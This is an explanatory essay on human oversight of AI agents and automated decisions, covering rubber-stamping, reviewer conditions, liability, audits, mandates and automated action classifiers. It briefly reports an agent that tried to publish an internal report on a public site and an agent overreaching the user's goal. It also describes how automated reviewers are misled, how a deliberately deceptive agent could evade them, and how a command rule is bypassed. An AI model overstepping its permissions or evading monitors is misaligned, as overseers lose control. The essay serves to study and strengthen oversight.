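If the law requires a human decision anyway, the first row matters most, and it supports giving that person an AI's advice. The last two rows matter more for deciding whether to add a person to an AI that can already decide. On average, adding a person improved the result when the person was better at the task than the AI and made it worse when they weren't.

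Two of the pooled results come from a single research team, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate both times. People asked to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. People asked to classify pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

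The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so ordinary reviewers probably resemble the bird-watchers in fewer tasks now. In one randomised study, GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient care tasks (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises both).

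*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the same experiments and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and had no way to find out whether she had been right. Only 10 of the 74 published studies included feedback on outcomes. People who got both this feedback and explanations from the AI tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = 0.30), while those who got explanations without feedback did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). The first estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the benefit of feedback is promising but unproven.

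Feedback can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, or appeared only then. A reviewer who hears a hundred times that the action she approved was harmless learns that there is little to look for. Feedback probably helps most when the machine is wrong often enough for her to learn its weaknesses.

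A loan officer also gets feedback only on the loans she approves. She can find out within months that a borrower isn't repaying, but if she lets the agent refuse the van buyer, who would have repaid in full, neither she nor the lender will ever know it was a mistake.

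## What separates a real decision from a rubber stamp?

An officer is a rubber stamp if she never examines an AI agent's proposals in a way that could lead her to refuse one. Approving every proposal doesn't prove that she is, since the agent may have made no mistakes. Her signature looks the same whether or not she examined the case, so a court or regulator has to look at the conditions she works under, or test what she does with a bad case.

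### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. First, she needs causal power, meaning she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button, or an objection that nobody acts on, gives her only a "pseudo-option". Second, she needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Third, she needs self-control, meaning she can choose any action open to her and carry it out, which she can't do if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Fourth, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risks and not just clear her queue.

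Philosophers usually require power, knowledge and self-control before they hold someone morally responsible. The paper therefore sums up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So a person without power or knowledge is both a poor overseer and the wrong person to blame morally, though the paper notes that legal responsibility can differ.

A year later, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, built on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance expressly offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency in this sense is hard to distinguish from causal power, and the change leaves out the point that a person with full power to intervene may be too tired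 to use it, although the guidance discusses attention elsewhere.

The EDPS guidance mostly expects organisations, rather than individual reviewers, to create these conditions. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many didn't, because managers set targets for how many went out. In the EDPS's view, the employees had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, at least in theory, but their targets gave them no reason to.

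### What the officer needs at work

All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. For the loan officer in our example, meeting the conditions depends on six things her employer can provide or withhold.

A human reviewer needs the authority to refuse, and her refusal has to take effect. If her manager routinely restores the agent's answer, she soon learns that objecting only causes delay. In Polish job centres, counsellors almost never changed the computer's profiles. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

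The person reviewing an agent's decision needs some information from outside the agent, because a summary the agent writes will repeat its mistakes and lead her to approve them. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing her the agent's answer only after she has formed her own view, so that the answer doesn't influence it.

A person without enough time to decide can only guess. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites a border agency figure that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. It also cites research on self-driving cars in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. A driver with three seconds to react is therefore not a real safeguard.

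Competence matters most in difficult cases. An officer who has never assessed a self-employed applicant can't tell a bad month from a failing business, so she will defer to the agent where it is most likely to be wrong. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's past failures.

The reviewer's caseload also needs a limit, because an employer can allow unlimited time per file and still expect 300 files a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 96 seconds for each file. If a proper reading takes eight minutes, she can read 60 files and has to approve the other 240 unread. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a question on whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift.

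Finally, a reviewer must not be worse off for refusing than for agreeing, whether through formal punishment or extra work. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. If every refusal takes a ten-minute report, an officer with 300 files will refuse very few. The employer could fix this by asking for an equally short reason in both cases.

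Even with all six, she may not want to find mistakes. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans she pays out has a reason to approve them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely but can't ensure them. The AI Act barely addresses the problem, since its list of what overseers must be able to do contains little about their motives.

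### When the person is there to take the blame

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that makes the decisions but includes a human to rubber-stamp them. One of his examples is border police who search passengers that an algorithm has selected from airline records. An officer can in theory ignore the selection, but Wagner thinks officers almost never do, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm's predictions. He bases this largely on conversations with people who know the system. The officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, while the software's developers are not.

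The arrangement also benefits the organisation because rules for fully automated decisions may not apply once a person takes part. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies also use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public. They recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence for it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even though she had only limited control over the technology, and so protects its reputation.

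During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off backup pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it was actually losing water through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect one misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filter that set off the accident. The newspapers still blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

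In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She alone bore criminal responsibility for an accident that Uber's engineers had also helped to cause.

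Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame. The technicians couldn't have known the machine was malfunctioning, and the fault emerged only after months of investigation. So blame seems most likely to fall on people who visibly took part and appeared to be in control. A log entry showing that a loan officer approved a payout at 14:03 puts her in that position, especially if the log omits that she had 300 files that day.

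Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and a court may look more closely at who controlled what. Wagner does address liability, and treats heavy liability for the operator as a sign that she is there to take the blame. Heavy liability alone is a poor sign, because surgeons carry it and make real decisions. A stronger sign is liability that greatly exceeds the person's control, and Wagner argues that liability should rise and fall with control.

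### Does personal liability make reviewers careful?

Supporters of personal liability can reply that a reviewer who may be fined or lose her licence will read before she signs. Sterz and colleagues agree that accountability could make people more attentive. They also suspect that having to explain an override could discourage people from making one, but they didn't test either effect.

A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose one in 100 payouts the agent proposes is wrong, and the officer has neither the time nor the documents to find out which. If she stops a sound payout, the complaints and delays cost her the equivalent of $20. If she lets a wrong one through, she pays a penalty.

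| Penalty for a wrong payout | Her average cost if she approves | Her average cost if she refuses | Her cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10.00 | $19.80 | Approve everything |
| $5,000 | $50.00 | $19.80 | Refuse everything |

At a penalty of $1,980, the reviewer switches from approving every payout to refusing every payout. No penalty makes her separate good payouts from bad ones, because nothing she sees distinguishes them. She probably couldn't keep refusing for long, since the lender would replace her with someone who approves.

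Now suppose she gets the original documents and enough time, so that she can catch 70% of the wrong payouts without stopping sound ones. With a $1,000 penalty, checking reduces her average cost from $10 to $3, so she will check if she values the effort at less than $7. With a $100 penalty, checking would save her only 70 cents, and she might not bother. Liability can therefore make a reviewer careful if she has the documents and time she needs.

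Real accidents also show the limits of punishment. More fear of it would hardly have helped the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Their own lives were at stake, which is a stronger incentive than any fine. When ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, they pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. Investigators listed inadequate training among the causes. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls, and at one stage lowering the nose, which was the right response, set off the stall warning again.

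Liability may also motivate people less when they have no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may not predict how carefully they would check a decision.

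Wagner points to European aviation law as a better model. Its "just culture" protects front-line staff from punishment for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. Under a similar rule, the lender could discipline an officer who had eight minutes for a file and never opened it, but the lender would be responsible if it had given her only 96 seconds. Officers would also be more willing to report mistakes, including their own.

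### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

One obvious way to find rubber stamps is to count how often the reviewer says no. Wagner thinks that a reviewer who disagrees with the machine only very rarely is "highly likely" to have too little agency. But the refusal rate depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how often the reviewer notices. If she never blocks sound payouts, then

refusal rate = agent's error rate × reviewer's catch rate.

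Suppose that two lenders each have an officer who reviews 10,000 payouts a year. Both officers block 80, all of which are wrong.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts the officer blocks | 80 (0.8%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Wrong payouts the agent proposes | 100 | 800 |
| Officer's catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong payouts that go out | 20 | 720 |
| Planted errors the officer catches, out of 200 | About 160 | About 20 |

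A regulator who sees only the 0.8% refusal rate can't tell the careful officer from the careless one, because the number of wrong payouts is unknown. Both would fail Wagner's test. Higher refusal rates are ambiguous too. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers departed from the recommendations in the right cases.

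To measure what share of mistakes each officer catches, the regulator has each lender add 200 payouts with known mistakes to the officer's queue over the year, and makes sure that none of them is paid. Lender A's officer catches about 160 and Lender B's about 20. With 200 planted errors, chance moves these catch rates by only four to six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference. With ten, an estimate of 80% could easily be off by 25 points. The regulator can also estimate how many mistakes the agent made. If Lender B's officer catches a tenth of them and blocked 80 real ones, the agent made about 800.

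The result holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones and the officer can't recognise them as tests. Planting also raises the error rate at Lender A from 1% to almost 3%, which may make the officer more alert. That matters little if the lender plants errors permanently, because any extra alertness then lasts all year. The regulator also needs the refusal rate, because an officer who blocks everything would catch all 200 planted errors.

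A regulator could test officers' judgement by taking 100 old borderline applications and randomly changing the recommendation that officers see. Planted errors can't test this, because in a case like our applicant's illness there is no agreed mistake to plant. If the officers refuse 85% of applicants when the agent recommends refusal but only 15% when it recommends a loan, the agent is making most of the decisions. If the two figures are close, the officers are judging for themselves. The EDPS checklist includes a related test, in which reviewers periodically decide cases without the system's help.

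### What a regulator can check, and how companies can game it

| Sign | What suggests a rubber stamp | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | No refusals at all in a group of cases where errors are likely | Set a quota, so that reviewers block trivial or random cases |
| Time per case | Less time than it takes to read the file | Keep the file open, or lock the "approve" button for a minute |
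| Planted errors | The reviewer misses most of them | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers beforehand |
| Reversals on appeal | Many appeals succeed | Make appeals difficult, or let a close colleague decide them |
| Records of reasons | Identical wording, or nothing beyond the agent's summary | Have an AI agent write varied reasons |

An overall refusal rate can hide a group of cases that nobody reviews properly. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a recruiting manager who studies the candidates a tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Suppose she rejects 10 of 20 green candidates and all 80 red ones. She has overruled the tool in 10% of cases, which looks healthy, but never in favour of a red candidate. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate rate for each kind of recommendation.

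A very short review time is convincing evidence of a rubber stamp, since nobody can read a 30-page file in five seconds. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Averages also mislead, because an officer who spends half an hour on each of 10 files and five seconds on each of the other 90 averages about three minutes per file. The regulator needs the time for every file and, if possible, a record of which documents the officer opened.

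Appeals are a biased sample, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 200 of 10,000 refused applicants appeal and half of them win, it doesn't follow that half of all the refusals were wrong. Few successful appeals could also mean that the person deciding them is rubber-stamping too. A more reliable test is for an independent expert to decide a random sample of cases again, including those that nobody appealed. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The EDPS warned in 2025 that sampling detects mistakes only after they have taken effect and may miss those affecting people outside the sample. Sampling therefore does little to protect the individual applicant, but it can still be a good test of the reviewer.

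Written reasons are weak evidence of a real decision now that an agent can write a different paragraph for every file. It is better evidence if the reviewer mentions relevant facts from the documents that the agent's summary left out. Under the ICO's *Human review*, organisations should log each override and the reasons for it. If reviewers have to give reasons only when they override the agent, agreeing is easier, so organisations should also ask for reasons in a random share of approvals.

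How well reviewers catch planted errors is the hardest of these signs to fake, provided the company doesn't choose the errors itself. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers misleading information, and the EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. But the checklist sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of anomalies to the organisation. A lender could therefore plant only misspelled names and report a 95% catch rate for an officer who has never opened a bank statement. To prevent this, a regulator could choose the anomalies, drawing on mistakes that agents have made, and keep the timing secret.

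## Should a person approve each action or the limits within which the agent acts?

An officer who gets 300 files a day can't examine them all. The lender could hire enough officers to decide every important case properly, or have a manager set a mandate within which the agent acts alone. Some scholars would rather have an institution decide whether anyone may use the system. AI companies have begun to replace most human approvals with a second AI system that checks the first.

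### A person for each consequential decision

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human decisions on grounds other than accuracy. Writing about criminal justice in 2019, they argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike an AI system, a judge can be put on trial. The argument also applies to lending, but less strongly. A loan officer may one day fall ill and need a loan, so she has some reason to care how lenders treat people who have been ill.

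Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, rejected such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argued that human decisions can be as biased and as hard to explain as a machine's, and that people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The evidence on rubber-stamping strengthens his case, because even if applicants have a right to a human decision, a person may simply sign what the machine decided.

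Defenders of the right can answer that employers could pay for a real decision, and in lending the cost is modest. Suppose again that the agent decides 2,000 applications a day and refuses 600. Reading each refusal for eight minutes takes 80 hours, a day's work for ten officers. At $40 an hour, that costs $3,200, or $1.60 per application, which a lender can afford if its loans average $15,000. An agent that edits code, however, may need hundreds of approvals a day, few of which justify eight minutes of review. It is therefore realistic to require a person to make whole decisions about people, but not to approve each of an agent's steps.

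### A person who sets the limits

Approving an agent's limits instead of each action lets a company concentrate its staff on fewer cases. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year and can spend 100 hours checking them. If a person approves every payment, each gets 36 seconds. If the agent can make payments of up to $10,000 without approval and only 200 payments are larger, each of those 200 gets half an hour.

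Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that the law should focus more on who delegated authority to an agent than on whether a human is nominally in the loop. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior review would take on legal duties by doing so, and would have to define the agent's authority in advance. They would still require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing and finance. Agents could therefore usually act within set limits, but a person would probably have to review our applicant's case.

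Since January 2018, when the MiFID II directive on financial markets began to apply, trading firms in the EU have had to set limits within which their algorithms trade. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides whether to place an order, when and at what price, and nobody approves the individual orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to test each algorithm and to have someone designated by senior management authorise it before the firm uses it or substantially changes it. The firm must also limit the price, value and volume of each order, and its systems must block any order that exceeds those limits. A trader and the firm's risk staff must monitor the algorithm in real time.

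The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff verify the order and a designated person authorises that specific trade. The firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat its strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system switches it off until a designated employee turns it back on. In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. A person therefore decides at the start, when a limit is reached and in emergencies, and the computer handles the rest.

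Limits work only if they block the orders that exceed them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up of warnings without having to scroll through them all, and so approved the mistake a second time. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no hard block, which would have rejected the whole order and required someone else to get involved.

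### How customers authorise an agent's purchases

By default, EU payment law is closer to requiring approval of each action. When a customer pays online, her bank normally has to authenticate her with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The bank must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee, so a thief can't change either afterwards.

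But the law also accepts advance authorisation, for instance for subscriptions and direct debits. If a customer authorised a company to collect payments without agreeing on an exact amount, and the company takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks, so she doesn't have to foresee every bill when she gives the authorisation.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses both approaches. If the customer is present, she signs a "cart mandate" for particular goods at a particular price. If she won't be there, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, such as one to buy two concert tickets at up to $200 as soon as they go on sale. An agent that finds only $250 tickets has to come back to her. A merchant that isn't sure what she wants can also ask her to confirm.

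An open-ended mandate fits EU authentication rules poorly, because the customer doesn't know the final price, and perhaps not the seller, when she sets it up. Companies may have to treat such purchases as payments started by the merchant, as they do with subscriptions. The customer would then authenticate herself when she sets up the mandate and not when the agent buys.

Companies also use mandates for their own payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes a case study of a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against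 the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. But a ceiling on the total wouldn't catch an error that overpaid one employee by $500 and underpaid another by the same amount.

| Mandate | Where a person acts | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | Authorises the algorithm, sets limits and monitors it | The system blocks the order, and a designated person can authorise an exception |
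| Direct debit | The customer authorises a company to collect | Often there is no fixed limit, but she can reclaim an unexpectedly large payment |
| Agent Payments Protocol, customer absent | The customer signs conditions in advance | The agent can't buy without new approval |
| Terminal 3's payroll agent | A director sets the agent's authority each month | Hardware blocks the action |

People can set limits as carelessly as they approve actions. By June 2026, roughly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing approval rules. Almost all of them had in effect allowed any command, so their rules saved them from approving each action but set no limits. About 5% of all command-line users explicitly allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

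Supporters of mandates can reply that these users wrote their rules alone, to avoid interruptions. A trader doesn't have the final say on the firm's limits, because risk staff who earn nothing from the trades must be involved. A law on mandates for AI agents could likewise require a total limit, an expiry date and approval by someone who doesn't benefit from a higher limit.

### An institution that has to justify the system

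In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. He also concluded that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed systems, because officials can say that a human makes the final decision and then blame that human when the decision goes wrong.

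Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. If our lender were a public agency, it would have to show, for example, how many planted errors its loan officers had caught, rather than just promise that they would review refusals.

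But even a well-justified system makes mistakes, and an institution that approved it on average results hasn't looked at the van buyer's case. Green's procedure is also designed for governments. Voters have no say over a private lender's software, and public review of every update would take too long if the lender changed its agent every few months.

Neither problem rules out Green's proposal. Institutional oversight can coexist with a right to appeal, and for private companies a supervisor such as the financial regulator, rather than the public, could review the evidence. To avoid endless reviews, the law could require a new one only after a substantial change, as the EU trading rules do for authorising algorithms. Green's most useful idea for other laws is that whoever relies on human review should first have to prove that it works. Legislators usually assume that it does until a scandal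 shows otherwise.

### Automated checks in place of most approvals

The main argument for automated checks is that human approval has performed poorly. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent may read files and edit most files in the user's project without review. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews most other actions before they happen.

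Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a long list of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, granting access rights, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier also blocks attempts to disable security tests. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

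A user can lift most of these blocks, but only by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The classifier always blocks sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for it, so she has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. A company can add its own absolute bans, or rules that always send certain types of command to a person.

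When automatic mode in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Automatic mode resumes once the user approves an action. This protects users only if they are there to answer. If the agent is running unattended and can't reach anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little harm, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative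 in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the agent would have had to ask the user 720 times.

Under OpenAI's *Auto-review* rules, the agent must stop after three denials in a row or ten in its last 50 reviews. The user can approve one more attempt at a denied action, but the automated reviewer checks that attempt too and may refuse it again. This reverses the usual order of prior approval because the machine can veto a person's decision, although the user can still switch the feature off.

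The most serious objection to these checks, raised by OpenAI's own researchers, is that the reviewer can approve actions it should block. In tests, people and AI systems misled it into approving commands, and it missed nearly 10% of test cases in which the agent had gone too far in pursuit of the user's goal. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

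However, human approval has most of the same weaknesses, since a request that looks innocent to an automated reviewer will probably look innocent to a tired programmer. Automated checks are also easier to test and improve. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An employer could not retrain thousands of users as quickly. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional monitoring, including reading the agent's reasoning, to find hidden intentions.

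The case for having a second AI system check an agent's actions is convincing for computer commands, but much less so for decisions about people. A classifier can recognise that an agent is about to delete something the user didn't mention. But whether an illness should count against a borrower isn't a question of danger or permission, so a second AI system that answered it would be making another automated decision.

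### Where programmers still want to decide themselves

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports interviews with engineers at three companies that use Claude Code's automatic mode. Anthropic published the interviews to promote the feature, but the engineers still described cases in which they review the agent's actions themselves. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses the automatic mode for all his own coding, but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set the agent not to send messages to other people without his approval.

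Zhou and Magnussen reserve human approval for actions that could do catastrophic damage or that affect somebody else. They evidently accept the agent's mistakes in their own files more readily than in a message to a colleague. A law might similarly let companies take risks with their own data while protecting applicants and employees.

### Can the limits be part of the model itself?

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which proposes rules for the behaviour of the AI models it develops itself rather than for their human reviewers (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

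THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) explains that the company plans to revise the code after a public consultation and use it to guide the models it develops from 2027.

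If training works, it would make every other arrangement safer, because a power to stop the agent is worth little if the agent resists. But training doesn't give anybody a reason to use that power, or show the lender which loans need approval. And it makes bad behaviour less likely, not impossible. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make the same point about written instructions, and contrast them with access controls. An agent might email customer data despite being told never to, unless it has no access to email.

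### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore combines several of these approaches in a voluntary framework for AI agents. Its government launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA issued an expanded version in May. IMDA considers it impractical for people to watch everything agents do, so it recommends that organisations first limit an agent's tools and access, and then require human approval at "significant checkpoints".

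IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests blocking it by default.

The framework's list of irreversible actions includes "sending communications" and "making payments". Taken literally, this would bring back the hundreds of daily approvals that IMDA wants to avoid. But the framework also gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a preset amount, so a company can presumably decide which payments are significant. This flexibility makes the framework workable, but it also lets a careless company set the threshold too high.

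IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, reviewers may have to give written reasons for either approving or rejecting, so that refusing is no harder than approving. Organisations should track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. IMDA rightly treats a low override rate as only a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

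A case study on CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, shows how approving individual actions can turn into setting the limits within which an agent acts. A user's approval of a file edit lasts for the session, and her approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. One click can therefore authorise hundreds of later actions that she never sees. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

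### What a mandate cannot do

Whoever sets the limits has to predict which cases will need a person. The lender's head of credit might not think of people who were ill for four months when she lets the agent refuse anyone who scores below 600. She could add a rule that the agent must refer unusual cases to an officer, but then the agent decides which cases are unusual, and it may not treat our applicant's low income as unusual.

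Even limits that somebody foresaw can fail for technical reasons. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish her code yet, the classifier blocks attempts to do so. But the agent condenses long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. Fixed rules can also miss cases. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't catch the same command if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push".

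A mandate also gives the applicant nobody to talk to. The head of credit may have set the cut-off a year before the applicant fell ill. She can answer for the cut-off in general, but she has never heard of this applicant and can't consider the applicant's explanation. A hearing requires a person who is available when the decision is made or when the applicant contests it, however well the company chose its limits.

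Finally, many small actions that each stay within the limits can add up to serious harm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. Each order was small, and Knight had no safeguard that stopped trading when its total position exceeded what it could afford.

Our lender could make a similar mistake with its limit of $20,000 per loan. If a faulty data feed led the agent to lend $15,000 to each of 1,000 people overnight, it would pay out $15 million without exceeding that limit. A daily limit of $3 million would stop it after 200 loans. On an unusually busy day, the daily limit would also make creditworthy applicants wait for an officer, but that would do much less harm.

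Totals don't reveal every harmful combination of actions. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent is allowed to read a confidential database and to send emails outside the company, but sending an email after reading the database could leak the data. They propose software outside the agent that evaluates each new step together with everything the agent has already done, and calls in a person when the sequence looks risky. Their paper contains no experiment, and someone would still have to specify which sequences are harmful.

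## Which decision points should require a person, and in what form?

A company can't decide where to put people, or set a sensible mandate, until it knows everything its agent can do. Nannini and colleagues therefore treat it as a provider's basic task under EU law to make an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Our lender's inventory would include refusing applicants, issuing contracts and paying out money, and perhaps some actions nobody had planned for, such as emailing an applicant's employer. Six criteria can then help the company decide which of these actions need a person and what that person should do.

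### Six criteria

The more severe an action's effects and the harder they are to reverse, the stronger the case for prior approval. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can move it. A contract is harder to undo because the other party has rights that remain even if the agent deletes the file. IMDA treats an action as harder to reverse if it triggers further obligations. For the lender, an officer should therefore approve an unusually large loan before the agent issues the contract, because by the time of the payout the lender already owes the money.

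It also matters whether the person affected accepted the risk. A programmer who lets an agent edit her own files has accepted that it may ruin them. Our applicant asked for a loan, but she didn't choose the lender's agent and can't inspect it, so she has a stronger claim to a hearing.

Some decisions, such as whether four months of illness should count against a borrower, require judgement because the rules don't settle them. These need a person with the authority to decide the case.

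Prior approval helps catch errors only if a person with enough time could detect them. Someone with the supplier's invoice can spot a wrong account number. But an engineer may carefully read a 4,000-line change to a program and still not see that the program will crash under heavy traffic. Trying the change on a small share of users first would reveal more.

The number of decisions limits what a person can do about each. A person can read ten a week carefully, but at 10,000 a day it is more realistic for the person to set limits on the agent and have the power to stop it.

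Finally, some decisions need an answerable person even if she would catch nothing.

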